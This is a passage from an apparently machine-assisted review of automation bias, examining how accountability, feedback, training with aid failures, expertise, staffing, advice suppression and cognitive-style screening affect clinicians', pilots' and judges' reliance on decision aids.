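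Dismissing alerts is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and it may be sensible if most alerts are useless. But an overloaded clinician who dismisses alerts could still make omission errors by assuming that the software would flag anything serious. Records of accepted and overridden alerts do not show these errors, because they exclude problems that the software missed.

Reading times from breast screening are also ambiguous. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The tag may have made them look less carefully. However, normal mammograms probably take less time anyway, and the researchers could not time radiologists who worked without the AI. They also calculated that if nobody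 had looked at the mammograms tagged as normal, which made up 57 per cent of the total, the AI-supported group would still have had a cancer detection rate about 17 per cent higher than the control group, so looking quickly at those images may have had little effect on detection.

Acceptance rates in court are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decisions, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time and others in which judges often overrode them. It also cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges would have done worse if they had accepted more of its advice.

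A useful field study would record the advice, the decision, the number of patients waiting at the time, and later evidence of who was right. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that gave child-protection workers a risk score from 1 to 20, meets part of this standard. It measured harm to children instead of agreement with the score, and compared the effects for simpler and more complex referrals. However, the complexity of a referral does not show how many cases a worker is handling, and the researchers could not rule out that seeing any score simply reminded workers to consider the family's history.

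### Accountability

A pilot who follows bad advice from a decision aid could crash, but most participants in experiments face no consequences for doing so. Researchers have tried to imitate real consequences by holding participants accountable. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

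*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives some support for this. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when they were accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, where telling them they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described the same association among students and commercial pilots, some of whom may also have taken part in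 the 1998 study.

The two findings are compatible if pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so that an experimenter's instruction adds little, but this is a guess. Feeling accountable may also be a sign of general conscientiousness, in which case making other pilots feel accountable would not necessarily reduce their errors. In their hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues likewise found that telling participants they were legally responsible did not make them check more.

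Real accountability could even increase reliance on an aid, as it might for the radiologists in the aneurysm study who worried about legal risk. If a hospital punishes doctors for overriding correct warnings but not for following false ones, its doctors will have a good reason to follow warnings.

The pilots in the 1998 study also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A hospital that relies on what staff say after an incident may therefore overestimate how carefully they checked.

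### Feedback and training with failures

In many experiments, participants never learn whether they were right, and the same is often true at work. A GP may not hear what happened to a patient who went to another clinic. If an aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the doctor learns of every error, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 cases is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If the doctor learns of only a tenth of the errors, the chance of seeing none in 200 cases is about the same.

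Complete feedback helps people learn how reliable an aid is, but they still learn slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After every decision, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards its true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent result influenced them strongly. Doctors may likewise distrust a good aid for a while after one memorable error, or trust a poor one after a run of successes.

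Training can include failures that people would seldom notice at work. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people trained to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while others were only told that failures could happen. Those who experienced the missed alarms later monitored the plant more closely and made fewer omission errors.

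They checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did and made just as many commission errors. People who learn that an aid's alarm can fail to sound apparently do not conclude that its diagnoses can also be wrong.

People who have seen an aid give a wrong diagnosis seem less likely to follow a later one. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings while the others opened 92 per cent. They went on checking even as the aid kept working and their trust in it slowly recovered.

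This is encouraging, though the difference depends on only 11 errors (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05). More checking would not have prevented all of them. Five of the 11 students had opened every necessary reading before following the wrong diagnosis, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues also point out that habits that take months or years to form at work had only a few hours to form in the laboratory. This research does not show how often a hospital would need to repeat such training.

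### Experts doing their own work

Some researchers suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias because participants don't care about the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found bias and four that did not. Of the studies that found bias, five had online workers do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had people with relevant expertise do tasks that were not part of their work. Three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so one of the counts is wrong.) All four studies that found no bias used experts and realistic tasks.

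Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little incentive to review advice carefully, because they earn more by finishing quickly. There are other explanations for the pattern. Experts know more, so they may spot errors that a motivated novice would miss. Studies of experts are often small, so some may have failed to detect a real bias. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can verify. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey's table tested a system on the experts it was designed for.

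The large effects of automation bias among radiologists rating mammograms and physicians consulting ChatGPT suggest that expertise and a familiar task are not enough to prevent it. If motivation protects experts, it probably comes from real consequences, which those experiments lacked, and not merely from doing a familiar task.

Trials in real screening programmes suggest that some aids are beneficial overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Automation bias may well have caused some errors, but the benefits evidently outweighed them.

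Expertise can also change after people start using an aid. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else could have caused the drop. But if using the aid did weaken the doctors' skills, an experiment with doctors who are new to an aid would underestimate the harm its mistakes could do years later.

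### Adjusting staffing and advice to workload

One practical proposal is to give people more time to check an aid's output. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of why staffing matters. In the model, doctors work faster the more they rely on the AI, and their speed affects how long patients wait.

A simple queue, used here only as an illustration, shows how strong this effect can be. With one doctor, random arrivals and consultations of random length, the average time from a patient's arrival to the end of the consultation is

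time = 1 ÷ (patients the doctor can see per hour − patients arriving per hour)

In a simple queueing model, if five patients arrive per hour and the doctor can see six, patients spend an average of one hour waiting and being seen. If carefully checking the decision aid's advice reduces the doctor's capacity to 5.5 patients per hour, that average doubles to two hours. A manager who demands more checking without adding staff may therefore put doctors under time pressure that leads them to stop checking.

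Extra staff could plausibly reduce automation bias, but nobody seems to have tested this in a workplace. The laboratory evidence supports the idea mainly for side tasks, such as watching gauges while steering. It gives much less reason to expect that a doctor with fewer patients would reject more bad advice about the patient being treated.

AI also may not free enough time to solve the problem. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, estimated that replacing one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram with AI would halve radiologists' screen-reading work but have only a low to moderate effect on their overall workload. The overall effect is limited because reading takes 30 to 60 seconds per examination and radiologists have many other duties.

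Another option is to show less advice when people are busy. The findings of Ancker and colleagues support removing repeated and uninformative alerts, whatever the workload. This would probably help clinicians notice more of the good alerts, but they would not necessarily follow fewer wrong ones.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests using a second model to judge an AI's predictions and withhold those that are probably wrong. This 2026 study used simulated clinicians. Under one rule, they always accepted the AI's prediction for patients who were elderly, severely ill or had certain other risk factors, and accepted it 20 per cent of the time for everyone else. The results depend on such assumptions, and these rules did not vary acceptance with workload.

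Withholding advice could also cause omission errors. A busy nurse who sees no warning can't tell whether the software found nothing or withheld a doubtful result, and may assume that the patient is safe. The display would at least have to show when the software withholds advice. Even then, people might trust the remaining advice too much. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes abstained.

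### Selecting or tailoring by cognitive style

Employers could also try to choose people who are less prone to automation bias, or give different people different versions of an aid. No study described here has tested either policy at work, and the questionnaires are poor tools for either. Merritt and colleagues' monitoring scale predicted what people said they would do rather than their observed behavior. Job applicants could easily guess the best response to a statement that automation needs little attention.

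Even a questionnaire that worked fairly well would misclassify many people. Suppose a hospital wants to find the 20 of its 100 doctors who are most susceptible to wrong advice. It flags the 20 with the worst scores, and scores have a correlation of 0.3 with susceptibility, which is probably generous. If both are normally distributed, only about seven of the 20 flagged doctors will be among the most susceptible. Flagging people at random would find four. The hospital would wrongly flag 13 doctors and miss another 13 who needed help.

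The harm from these misclassifications depends on how the hospital uses the scores. An extra prompt would slow down the 13 wrongly flagged doctors and might make them reject some good advice. Using the scores for hiring or promotion would be much worse, since it could damage careers for almost no gain in safety. The 13 susceptible doctors who passed might also take their scores as proof that they don't need to check the aid's advice.

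The hospital might not know which scores to look for. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoyed thinking agreed with wrong advice more often than others did when they saw it immediately. A hospital that selected these people, or exempted them from prompts to think, could have increased its errors. Hiring more sceptical doctors could easily have made the results worse too, because Goddard's GPs missed far more right answers by ignoring good advice than they lost by following bad advice.

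Tailoring an aid to how people use it seems more promising than tailoring it to how they describe themselves. Software could detect that a doctor has accepted 50 alerts without opening the evidence and prompt the doctor to check the next one. Strickland and colleagues mention that models of how trust changes might let automation respond when an operator trusts it too much or too little. They also describe one such model that fitted some people's judgements reasonably well but failed for others, who changed their minds faster than it predicted. An aid that adapts to behaviour would therefore also be wrong about some users, although it could correct its estimate as they worked.
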